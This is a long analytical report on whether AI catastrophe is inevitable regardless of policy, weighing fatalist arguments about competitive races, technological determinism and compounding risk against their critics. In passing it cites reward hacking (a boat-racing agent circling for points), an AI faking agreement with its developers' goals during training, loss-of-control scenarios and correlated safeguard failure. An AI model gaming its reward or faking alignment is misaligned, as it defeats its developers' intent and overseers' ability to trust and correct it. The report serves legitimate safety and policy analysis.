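# Is AI catastrophe inevitable whatever policy is adopted? The fatalist argument and its critics

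## What it means to say that AI catastrophe is inevitable

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a catastrophe means that AI or its misuse causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control over the future, or harm on a comparable scale. Many people who work on AI think such a catastrophe is possible and argue about how likely it is. Fatalists make the stronger claim that it will happen whatever laws, treaties or safety measures governments adopt, because competition forces developers to continue and the technology spreads to anyone who wants it. Critics reply that policy can still affect whether and when anyone builds dangerous AI, and how much damage it does.

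Only a few organisations, called frontier developers, build the most capable AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training a frontier model takes vast amounts of computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in chips or arithmetic operations. The result is a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can watch how customers use the model and can withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it, and nobody can recall it.

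Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, is harder than it sounds. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system whose designers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to steer in circles, collecting points indefinitely, instead of winning the race. The worry about catastrophe is largely that the same kind of error will occur in a system far more capable than its makers.

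The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. It does not exist yet, but according to Borretti's *On Inevitability* (2026), AI went from barely stringing a sentence together to autonomous cybercrime in five years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that coding agents now play a crucial part in engineering new AI systems. It also says that many experts expect AI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade, and that a few think it already does.

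### Three claims and one comparison

Put plainly, the fatalist says that advanced AI will end in catastrophe and that nothing anyone does will stop it. Three separate claims sit inside that sentence:

1. Someone will build AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. Once built, it will cause one.
3. No feasible policy changes either of these facts.

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from a two-premise argument of this form and identify four main ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming powerful enough; humanity might ban the research; powerful AI might have goals that leave people unharmed; or people might reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would lead them to harm people. A fatalist has to rule out all four. A scientific barrier would save humanity without any policy, so the fatalist needs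 a confident forecast about technology as well as pessimism about governments.

Fatalism is the claim that P(catastrophe | policy) is close to 1 for every feasible policy, including the best one. It is stronger than pessimism about the present course, which is only the claim that P(catastrophe | present policy) is high.

One hypothetical forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% if governments carry on as they are, and at 40% if the major powers sign and enforce a treaty. She is a deep pessimist with a stronger reason than almost anyone to want the treaty. Another puts the chance at 99% with or without the treaty, which makes him a fatalist. The nine-point gap between their forecasts for the present course matters much less than their disagreement about what the treaty would do. Fatalism also requires a high chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts it at 2% with or without a treaty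 thinks the treaty useless but is not a fatalist.

The probability also splits into two factors, one for each of the ways policy might act:

P(catastrophe | policy) = P(built | policy) × P(catastrophe | built, policy)

For the product to stay at 99%, neither factor can fall below 99%. Suppose a treaty had only a 30% chance of preventing construction and did nothing for safety. The product would drop from 99% to about 69%, which is still dreadful but too low to support fatalism. The fatalist therefore has the heavier burden of proof, because a single feasible policy that works tolerably well would refute the claim.

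Cappelen and his co-authors count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of the ability to make meaningful choices as catastrophes. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political control but let people run their private lives. This report uses a wider definition that includes such a loss of control if it is permanent. Catastrophe is more likely under this definition, so the fatalist's position is somewhat easier to defend.

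### Views that resemble fatalism

People most often confuse fatalism with a high personal estimate of the probability of doom. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several such estimates. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These figures are alarming, but none is close to 100%. The paper also proposes a treaty, which would make little sense if the estimates implied that treaties are futile.

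Even an estimate near 90% would leave open whether catastrophe is inevitable under every policy, because it combines a forecast of what AI will do with a forecast of what governments will do. If the pessimist above thinks the treaty has a 5% chance of adoption, her overall estimate is 87.5% (0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40%). Anyone who heard only that figure might take her for a fatalist, although her pessimism is mostly about whether governments will sign the treaty.

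Conditional pessimism is the view that catastrophe follows if a certain kind of AI is built. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. On this view, policy can still prevent catastrophe, and MIRI concludes that governments should respond quickly. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that humanity can still "hit the brakes".

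Readers often drop the condition. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the magazine Reason, says the book claims that research will inevitably produce superintelligence and that superintelligence will inevitably kill everyone, but then attacks the book's plan for preventing this. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, call MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic" because MIRI thinks disaster is virtually certain without drastic intervention, though they grant that the narrative leaves a narrow window for international action. By that standard, a doctor would be a fatalist for saying that an infection will kill the patient unless it is treated. Their complaint that MIRI leaves room for only one remedy is fairer, but the outcome still depends on policy in MIRI's view.

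Technological determinism comes closer to the fatalist's first claim. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines its strong form as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates how society changes. Few people defend that version. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave a more careful one in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that technology only creates options, and that military and economic competition forces societies to take them. A group can ignore a new tool until a rival gains an advantage from it, but then it must adopt the tool or lose resources to those who have.

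Dafoe's mechanism supports the prediction that someone will build advanced AI, but not a conclusion about whether the result will be good or bad. It also works better for some technologies and periods than others, and Dafoe notes that military competition has weakened in modern times. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish two groups among those who expect AI to transform society. "Strong" believers think the transformation is certain, while "weak" believers think it is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible. Only the strong version could support fatalism, and only when combined with the claim that the transformation will be a disaster.

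Philosophers use the word "fatalism" for something else again. In their sense, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* explains, it is the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do, and the arguments for it come from logic or from God's foreknowledge. Nothing in the AI debate depends on those arguments. (The ancient Idle Argument, on which effort is pointless if the outcome is fated, does have a modern relative among people who see no reason to act.)

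A closer match is the last meaning listed in Craig's *Fatalism* (1998), that human choice and action have no influence on future events. Craig finds this barely coherent, rightly if it is a claim about all events. The AI fatalist makes the narrower claim that choices affect a great deal, but that their effects on this one outcome cancel out. That is coherent, because social systems sometimes offset the effects of a policy. If one country restricts AI and its researchers move to another, the restriction has real effects, but frontier AI still advances. Whether such offsetting is ever strong enough to cancel every policy is a question of fact.

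### Inevitable by when?

Calling an outcome "inevitable" also leaves the time frame unstated. Borretti, writing in August 2026, points out that almost anything will happen over the whole future of humanity. Human extinction is inevitable in that sense, if only because of thermodynamics. He proposes replacing the word with "n-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years, so that a speaker has to say whether superintelligence is unavoidable within ten years or within a million.

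When a claim of inevitability gives no date, people go from believing that machines will surpass humans one day to concluding that developers may as well build superintelligence today. Borretti compares this to saying that since one must die someday, one might as well die this afternoon.

Whether a ban's failure is inevitable depends on how long the ban has to last. Suppose a worldwide ban on superintelligence had a 1% chance of collapsing in any given year. It would have about a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. Its failure could rightly be called inevitable over millennia, even though the ban would be a good bet for the next decade. Cappelen and colleagues ask for a ban that could hold for thousands of years, a standard few human institutions could meet. But a temporary ban would still be useful, since people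 could use the added decades to learn how to align the systems they had put off building.

Borretti also denies the dated claim. He argues that superintelligence is not 10-inevitable because so few actors can push the frontier: two companies in one city, spending hundreds of billions of dollars, with only the United States and China in the race. His count of two companies is narrow, since he names Google DeepMind among the laboratories that trade researchers from the same small pool. The concentration is still a reason to doubt that progress would continue if a government were determined to stop it, but it is weaker evidence that any government will be. He asserts that the companies have little political power to resist regulation, which needs testing against their conduct.

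### What counts as feasible

The remaining term is "feasible", and the whole dispute can depend on its meaning without either side noticing. The founder of Evitable, a group that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, proposes in *AI is not inevitable* that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and verify one another's compliance. No law of physics rules this out. Many people tell him the plan is unrealistic, and he answers that the barriers are "political, not technical". A fatalist can agree with him and still believe that catastrophe is inevitable, because a policy can't prevent it if no government will adopt that policy.

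If "feasible" means physically possible, fatalism is almost certainly false, because the world's governments could close the chip factories next year if they all chose to. If it means only what governments are going to do anyway, fatalism is just a forecast about the present course, and "whatever policy is adopted" covers only one policy. Under a useful definition between these two, a policy is feasible if governments and companies could adopt and enforce it after changes in opinion, leadership or incentives of a kind that has happened before. The record of past restraint and the behaviour of today's companies and states are then both evidence about whether fatalism is true.

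The claim is also ambiguous about who lacks the power to prevent catastrophe. The encyclopedia defines an inevitable event as one that no one can prevent. One developer probably cannot prevent superintelligence by stopping work, and perhaps one country cannot either, but it does not follow that all of them together cannot. The treaty paper describes the companies as stuck in a collective action problem, a situation in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. People escape such problems only some of the time.

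Opinions about feasibility also change. In an older interview with Scientific American, Yudkowsky could not see how any law he might reasonably decree would delay AI for long on a planet full of computers. Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a "death with dignity" strategy for MIRI, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. He now campaigns for a halt. Such beliefs can change the facts they describe. Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was and raced to be first. A fatalist may accept this and add that nobody can change those beliefs in time.

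### Four positions

The fatalist thinks both factors in the equation above stay near 1 under every feasible policy. Committed fatalists are hard to find in print. More often, people express fatalism as a mood or use it as an excuse to build the AI before someone else does.

Others are as confident as the fatalist that advanced AI is coming, but they welcome it. The founders of the start-up Mechanize, for example, think the automation of human work is both unavoidable and desirable. The investor Marc Andreessen rejects determinism in theory, but Oldenburg and Papyshev find a version of it in his manifesto, which treats markets and technology as the only way to achieve prosperity and regulation as an obstacle. People in this camp think catastrophe is unlikely and worry instead about delay.

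Advocates of restraint, such as Evitable and MIRI, want governments to slow, limit or halt the development of AI capabilities through treaties or chip controls. They may fear superintelligence as much as any fatalist does, but they think policy can keep people from building it, at least for long enough to matter.

Advocates of resilience try to make society better able to withstand and recover from harmful uses or failures of AI. They can accept that the technology will arrive and spread. Dafoe's examples are a vaccine prepared before the disease appears and a seat belt, which engineers could have invented before the car. He also warns that it is hard to predict which technology will come next and what it will do, so defenders may prepare for the wrong threat. Restraint and resilience compete for money and political attention, but if restraint delayed the technology, it would also give people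 more time to build defences.

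## The case that advanced AI will be built whatever governments do

To show that policy cannot prevent catastrophe, a fatalist first has to show that somebody will build dangerously powerful AI under every feasible policy. The usual case rests on competition:

1. Advanced AI promises its builders vast rewards, in money and in power, that nothing else can supply.
2. Many companies and states can pursue those rewards.
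3. When one of them abstains, another takes its place.
4. No authority stands over all of them and can make them stop together.

So someone will build it, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Much of the argument's appeal is that it does not depend on anyone being greedy or malicious. If it is right, replacing a reckless chief executive with a careful one, or persuading a single government, changes only who builds it first.

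### The competitive trap

*Meditations on Moloch*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014), is the best-known account of this kind of trap. Alexander takes Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses the name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farmer runs one, they each make $700. Then a farmer called Steve switches his off. He makes $999 while his neighbours make $699, and before long they switch theirs off too.

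Good intentions don't help, because each farmer earns more by polluting. If *k* farms are polluting, a farm without a filter earns 1,000 − *k* dollars a month and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*. A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to dirtier water, so he gains $299 however many others are polluting. With the other 999 farms polluting, the last farmer to keep his filter would lose $299 a month and go out of business.

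Alexander thinks the same thing happens wherever people compete for one good and can get more of it by sacrificing another. Those who make the sacrifice prosper and the rest die out. In the end, everyone has about the same relative position as before but a worse life. He thinks spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold this process back, but that technology weakens all three.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that making them even slightly less so, say 95% selfish, could let them escape. That would not be enough in the lake example. Switching off one filter costs the other 999 farmers $999 between them. A farmer who values a neighbour's dollar at five cents of his own weighs that as a cost of about $50 against a gain of $299. He would have to value it at about thirty cents before he left the filter on. The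 reply works better for AI, because a developer who really believes that it will kill everyone, himself included, needs no altruism to hold back.

The more familiar remedy is an outside authority, and Alexander allows for it. In his example of parents who take second jobs to outbid one another for houses near good schools, he makes an exception for a government willing to ban second jobs. A lake usually has a government that can require filters, but there is no world government, so the fatalist's argument depends heavily on the claim that nobody can make all the competitors stop together.

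AI is a harder case than the lake in one respect. If only 301 of the thousand farmers kept their filters, they would still be slightly better off than if nobody did, so a partial agreement is worth having. But a single developer that builds a lethal superintelligence does all the damage, however many others abstain. On the other hand, the few organisations that can build frontier AI are much easier to bring together than a thousand fish farmers.

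*The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction*, the opening chapter of the book *Driven to Extinction*, applies the trap to AI and concludes that no regulatory framework will stop superintelligent artificial general intelligence (AGI) from being built. It argues that a company with strict safety rules loses to one that drops them, because safeguards are expensive and reduce performance. A country that slows down gives its rival a reason to speed up. Even if every government signed a ban, the chapter argues, some would carry on in classified laboratories, companies would look for ways round the rules, and a black market would appear. Chips will get cheaper and expertise will spread, until even small groups outside state control can build AGI.

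These pressures are real, but the chapter treats each one as if it always prevailed. For instance, it says AI companies will exploit loopholes as drug companies have. Drug companies do exploit loopholes, but they also spend years on trials before they can sell a new medicine. The chapter also concedes that building AGI now takes enormous resources. That makes a secret project or a black market difficult for now, and whether it stays difficult depends on how fast training gets cheaper.

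A deeper problem is that the two halves of the fatalist's case are in tension. According to the chapter, the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive military and economic advantage, but AGI will soon escape anyone's control. A leader who believed that control would soon be lost would have little reason to seek the advantage. The race therefore continues only while the people in it doubt the danger, think the risk is worth taking, or expect someone else to build AGI anyway. The fatalist has to explain why no evidence or argument will change their minds in time.

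### A future already written

Another argument for the same conclusion draws on the history of technology. In October 2025, Mechanize's three founders, who came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, argued that nobody can choose to prevent advanced AI from being built.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled roughly which technologies humanity will develop and in what order. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than the ship's captain people like to imagine. In their view, banning some technologies and pushing others can put barriers in the stream's way, but these only delay the water in reaching the valley floor.

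Their evidence comes from inventors who duplicated one another's work and from civilisations that developed separately. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain first ran their jet engines about a month apart. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met a people whose history had been separate from theirs for more than 10,000 years but who also had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army. The founders infer that the problems a society faces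 often have only one efficient solution.

The essay acknowledges exceptions. Countries have restricted nuclear power, but they could burn coal instead. Nobody has developed human cloning, but it would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive edge. The essay therefore defends a narrower rule than its image of a stream suggests, which is that societies cannot forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. It counts AI as such a technology because a machine can in principle do any task. It also argues that tools that only assist workers will lose out, since a person with a better vacuum cleaner still cleans one room at a time, while a factory can turn out a thousand robots for a thousand rooms. The essay, which ends by inviting readers to apply for a job, concludes that the only choice left is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others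 to bring it about.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replied the same month. His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago grants that technological forces are powerful but thinks the founders use them as an excuse, and that they need recruits to believe in inevitability because good AI researchers are so scarce. (He also has something to sell, since his own company, Workshop Labs, builds AI meant to keep people in work.)

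He also argues that nothing could refute the narrower rule, because the founders can judge whether a technology's advantage was decisive by whether it spread. This is a fair complaint about how they handle history. It is a weaker objection to their claim about AI, because they have said in advance that AI's advantage is decisive, and few people who fear superintelligence would disagree. But a rule that covers only technologies with decisive advantages has far fewer cases to support it than a rule about technology in general. The founders' main case is nuclear weapons, which nine countries possess and most countries have never built.

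### How often inventors duplicate one another

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled a list of about 150 duplicated inventions in 1922. The sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961 and, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts, noticed that scholars had been rediscovering the pattern since at least the early nineteenth century. Such lists show that duplication happens, but not how often. To learn its frequency, the economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that also counted the ideas nobody duplicated.

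Rates of simultaneous discovery are low. In a survey of 1,947 academics in 1966, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists lodge their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, so researchers can see when two teams have worked on the same protein. This happened with 2.9% of proteins. American patent disputes suggest a rate of only about 0.02% for inventions.

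Clancy then asks what would happen if a discoverer dropped an idea. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody publishes it for twenty years is between 54% (0.97²⁰) and 67% (0.98²⁰). He warns that this calculation treats all ideas alike and assumes that the yearly chance never changes.

When scientists lose contact, their research also diverges. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to their pre-war share, and the two sides' research topics grew less alike each year. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague and found that Soviet researchers had already worked extensively on such questions.

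These findings are evidence against the idea that technologies appear almost by themselves once the conditions are right, but they are much weaker evidence against a prediction about AI today. Most of the ideas in the studies were minor. Clancy finds that duplication is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and everyone knows that AI is big. The leading developers also hire from the same small pool of researchers, so if one of them dropped a promising line of work, another would probably pursue it.

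The argument is weaker when applied to the early history of AI, when few people expected much from it. Drago points out that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although secrecy would have been more profitable. Donors gave money to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT even though most people there did not think it would succeed. Drago believes that choices like these brought general AI decades closer. If he is even partly right, the two-year gap before GPT-4 shows how fast things move once rich organisations are trying, but not how long the world would have waited if they had not tried.

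The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish is weaker still. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. Drago replies that people in ancient Mexico knew about wheels but put them on toys and never on carts, although the Maya built paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long. The Incas kept llamas but loaded goods onto their backs rather than having them pull carts. Evidently, people can know about an efficient solution for centuries without using it.

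The reasoning may also be circular, as the blogger criticalmaas argues in *No True Scotland*. Someone who recognises civilisations by their monuments, roads and standing armies will find that civilisations converge on these. The surviving evidence is also skewed. In the second century the Kushan people built wooden towers in what is now Peshawar that dwarfed almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down.

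A determinist can answer that none of these societies lived under modern capitalism. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner, whom criticalmaas quotes, thought that technical change follows a more predictable path where market forces guide it. criticalmaas doubts that anyone can clearly separate modern from premodern technology. But Heilbroner's point holds even if the difference is only one of degree, and it supports the determinist's case on AI, where companies and states are competing hard.

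### Selection by war and trade

Dafoe's version of determinism is more careful than Mechanize's. He named it military–economic adaptationism in 2015, and it holds that societies must adopt a useful tool or lose out to rivals that have it. The process works much like natural selection. After enough conquest and copying, the winning arrangements are everywhere, whether or not anyone likes them. Alexander gives the example of farming, which may have left people sicker and less free than hunting and gathering did, yet farming peoples displaced the rest.

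Dafoe also thinks that determinists and their critics can both be right, because they tend to look at different scales. A historian of one laboratory sees people arguing and making choices, most of which seem to make little difference when historians study whole continents over centuries. AI policy fits neither scale well, since it concerns the whole world but only over a few decades.

The behaviour of modern states gives the mechanism some support. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that competition between countries makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion if they fall behind. On this account, the pressure varies with international relations, so diplomacy could reduce it, whereas the fatalist argument requires it to stay strong under every policy. Their argument is also about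 adoption, and they note that states rely overwhelmingly on technology invented abroad. It therefore better explains why AI would spread once it exists than why someone must build it.

Selection also requires that some countries lose wars because they neglected a new weapon, so that their neighbours learn from the defeat. No country can yet lose a war for lack of superintelligence, because nobody has one. The pressure to build it therefore has to come from leaders' expectations, which may be wrong or change.

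### Eventually, and within decades

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* popularized the subject, states the long-run claim most precisely. His technological completion conjecture is that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases.

The proviso concerns research in general, so if governments banned superintelligence and let the rest of science continue, the conjecture would still imply that someone eventually builds it. But the conjecture gives no date. It also applies to protective technology, so if a reliable method of aligning AI is possible, humanity will eventually obtain that too. Whether people survive may then depend on which arrives first, and the conjecture doesn't predict the order.

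Bostrom was an early advocate of influencing the order in which technologies arrive, which he called differential technological development. Drago sees no reason why tools for cyberattack must come before tools for cyberdefence, and cites renewable energy to show that the order can change. Governments and investors funded it while it was still uncompetitive, and it now competes with fossil fuels on cost. This is good evidence that money can make a safer technology arrive sooner. But societies kept burning coal throughout, so it is poor evidence that they can do without the dangerous one.

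Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, reaches a similar position from the research on innovation. He borrows the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of replaying history to see whether it turns out the same. History is hard to repeat because the number of possible technologies is probably enormous, people explore them haphazardly, and whichever ones get an early lead tend to keep it, often for accidental reasons. But the useful technologies may be few, and inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. He concludes that policy can probably greatly change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major ones will tend to turn up eventually.

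The fatalist argument needs more than the claim that advanced AI will be built eventually, because the delay before a technology is adopted can be long. *Human agency at stake*, a LessWrong post by senyakk, responds to a colleague's argument that a few people and moments have outsized effects on history, so that technological paths diverge. senyakk agrees with Mechanize that automation is inevitable unless some cataclysm intervenes. Movable type and the submarine both caught on eventually, but movable type was rediscovered only after centuries, and navies did not fight with submarines until almost two centuries after Cornelius Drebbel built the first one in 1620. Even a delay a tenth as long as the submarine's would give researchers nearly twenty more years to work on alignment. senyakk also leaves open where and how fast companies deploy automation, and who benefits from it.

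In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller calls himself a technodeterminist but objects to comparing technology to a stream that must reach the sea. Plenty of the world's water is not in the sea, since some sits in mountain lakes and some has been frozen for more than a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live without much of modern technology. Keller also thinks that even when an outcome is inevitable, it matters how it comes about. In his example, Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

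The Amish are a poor model for a global ban because their restraint does not stop anyone else. The end of empire is a more useful comparison because nobody could put it off for ever, but some governments handled it far better than others. The comparison would not help if every route to superintelligence ended in extinction, but that is a claim about whether safeguards can work, and the history of invention does not establish it.

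### Those who welcome the outcome

Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as it can, often share the fatalist's belief that nobody can stop it. The philosopher Nick Land wrote of the Earth being "captured by a technocapital singularity" and sided with the singularity. Mechanize's founders are more cheerful, and expect full automation to bring great abundance, cures that extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain.

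They are not entirely confident in their optimism. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed there was a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. The company says people will live on investments, welfare and charity, but someone could accept its determinism and still doubt this.

Even if advanced AI is inevitable, it does not follow that people should help build it. Barnett and colleagues concede that barriers can cause delay, and they want to hire engineers to speed things up, so they evidently think that individual effort affects the timing. A person can consistently believe that something will happen anyway and work to have it sooner, so Drago is wrong to accuse them of inconsistency by comparing them to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one.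 But speeding up AI is still a choice with consequences, and it needs a separate defence. Keller says that people who do so should not pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity", since a faster pace leaves society less time to prepare. Someone who expects a catastrophe has even less reason to take part, because each year of delay gives everyone another year of life.

### How strong the premises have to be

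The claim about rewards is the most secure of the four premises, since hardly anyone disputes that advanced AI would be worth a great deal to whoever controlled it. But the fatalist's argument also requires the dangerous kind of AI to offer much more than safer kinds do. Drago suggests that highly capable narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could supply many of the same benefits, though he admits that this is speculative. If he is wrong, people will still be tempted to build more general systems, but only if they think they will survive them.

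How many actors there need to be depends on how determined each of them is. Suppose *n* actors could build superintelligence, and each has an independent probability *p* of holding back over some period. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then

P(built) = 1 − *p*ⁿ

If each actor is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 19% with two actors and 88% with twenty, and it takes forty-four to reach 99%. If each is only 50% likely to hold back, seven are enough. So the fatalist needs either many capable actors or a few who are almost certain to go ahead. There are not many at the frontier now, but cheaper training could change that, which makes the spread of the technology essential to the argument.

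The formula also assumes that the actors decide independently. A treaty or a frightening accident would influence all of them at once, so even a large number might hold back together.

If a single company abstains from building advanced AI, another will plausibly take its place, and the same is probably true of a single country over a longer period. But top researchers can be hard to replace. According to Drago, Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and reportedly had to add another five hundred million. If enough such people declined to work on superintelligence, progress would slow, though it might not stop. And if all the leading actors abstain under an agreement, any replacement must come from outside the group, with far less money, talent and compute. Catastrophe is inevitable only if such outsiders always exist and catch up before anyone can stop them.

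Finally, the absence of a world government does not prove the fatalist's case, because states sometimes restrain one another through treaties, threats or control of something that everyone needs. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, adds that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. He grants that it is not very coordinated now, but thinks the trend is upward. A long-run trend does not guarantee a treaty in the next ten years, but the fatalist has to rule one out.

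## The case that safeguards will fail however good they are

Even if somebody is certain to build dangerously powerful AI, catastrophe follows only if the safeguards around it fail. The fatalist therefore has to explain why no amount of skill or money could make them good enough. One explanation is that even small risks add up over time. Another is that competition favours AI systems and institutions that do not serve people. A third is that safety measures may only postpone the disaster and make it bigger.

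### Small risks that add up

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is *p* every year, whatever happened in the years before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. So

P(catastrophe within *T* years) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ

If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of one is 63% over a century and 95% over three. Better safeguards only slow the rise towards 100%. If they cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the total chance still reaches 63% after a thousand years.

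The chance of an accident grows with the number of developers, just as the chance that someone decides to build does. If each of *N* developers independently has a chance *q* of losing control of its system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. If *q* is 5%, that chance is 23% for five developers and 92% for fifty. A risk that looks tolerable in one company could be disastrous across an industry, so the overall risk depends heavily on how quickly the number of capable developers grows.

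The weak point is the assumption that the yearly risk never changes. If the risk is *p*₁ in the first year, *p*₂ in the second and so on, the chance of surviving for ever is the product

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is close to e⁻ᵖ, so the product is close to e raised to minus the sum of all the yearly risks. If that sum is finite, and no single year's risk is 100%, the product stays above zero and humanity has some chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

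For example, suppose the risk is 1% a year for the first decade and halves each decade after that, to 0.5%, 0.25% and so on. The yearly risks add up to 10 × (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …) = 20%. The chance of surviving for ever is about e⁻⁰·², or 82%, which leaves a total risk of about 18%. More than half of that falls in the first decade. If policy halved the starting risk to 0.5%, the total would drop to under 10%.

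But even a falling risk leads to catastrophe eventually if it falls too slowly. Suppose it is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving *T* years is then 99/(99 + *T*), which is about 50% after a century, 9% after a thousand years and zero in the limit. The formula doesn't show how fast the risk will fall. The critic needs a reason to expect rapid improvement, such as a method of alignment that keeps working once researchers have found it, and the fatalist needs a reason not to expect it.

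### Where independence fails

Both calculations also treat each year or each developer as an independent risk. A forecaster who says "1% a year" may be unsure whether AI is perfectly safe or carries a 2% risk every year, and give the two possibilities even odds. Her estimate for the first year is then 1%, but her estimate for the century is 43% rather than 63%, and it can never go above 50% however long the period. Each year without a catastrophe should also make her a little more confident that AI is safe.

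Developers' failures are not independent either. Developers use similar training methods and copy one another's safety techniques, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. If fifty developers each had a 5% chance of failure, the chance that at least one failed would be 92% if their failures were independent, but only 5% if either all failed or none did. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between.

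Within a single company, however, shared weaknesses make safeguards more likely to fail together. Developers increasingly use several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If the same conditions defeat all ten, the chance of total failure is still 10%.

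To see how much the weaknesses overlap, they checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, including a sudden jump in capabilities and an AI that learns early in training to fake agreement with its developers' goals. The techniques that are easiest to add to current systems shared almost all of their weaknesses. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. The options that are safest on paper require much bigger sacrifices. For instance, Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, would probably be less capable than its rivals for the foreseeable future.

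Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory, and it rests on reasoning rather than experiments. If they are roughly right, today's layers of safeguards give much less protection than one would expect from their number. But the problem is partly money. They doubt that private companies will pay for the more expensive techniques while competitors are close behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects could. Two techniques would also cover most of each other's weaknesses if researchers can make them work together. In one, two AIs debate in front of a human judge, and the other alters a model's internal representations.

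### Selection for selfishness

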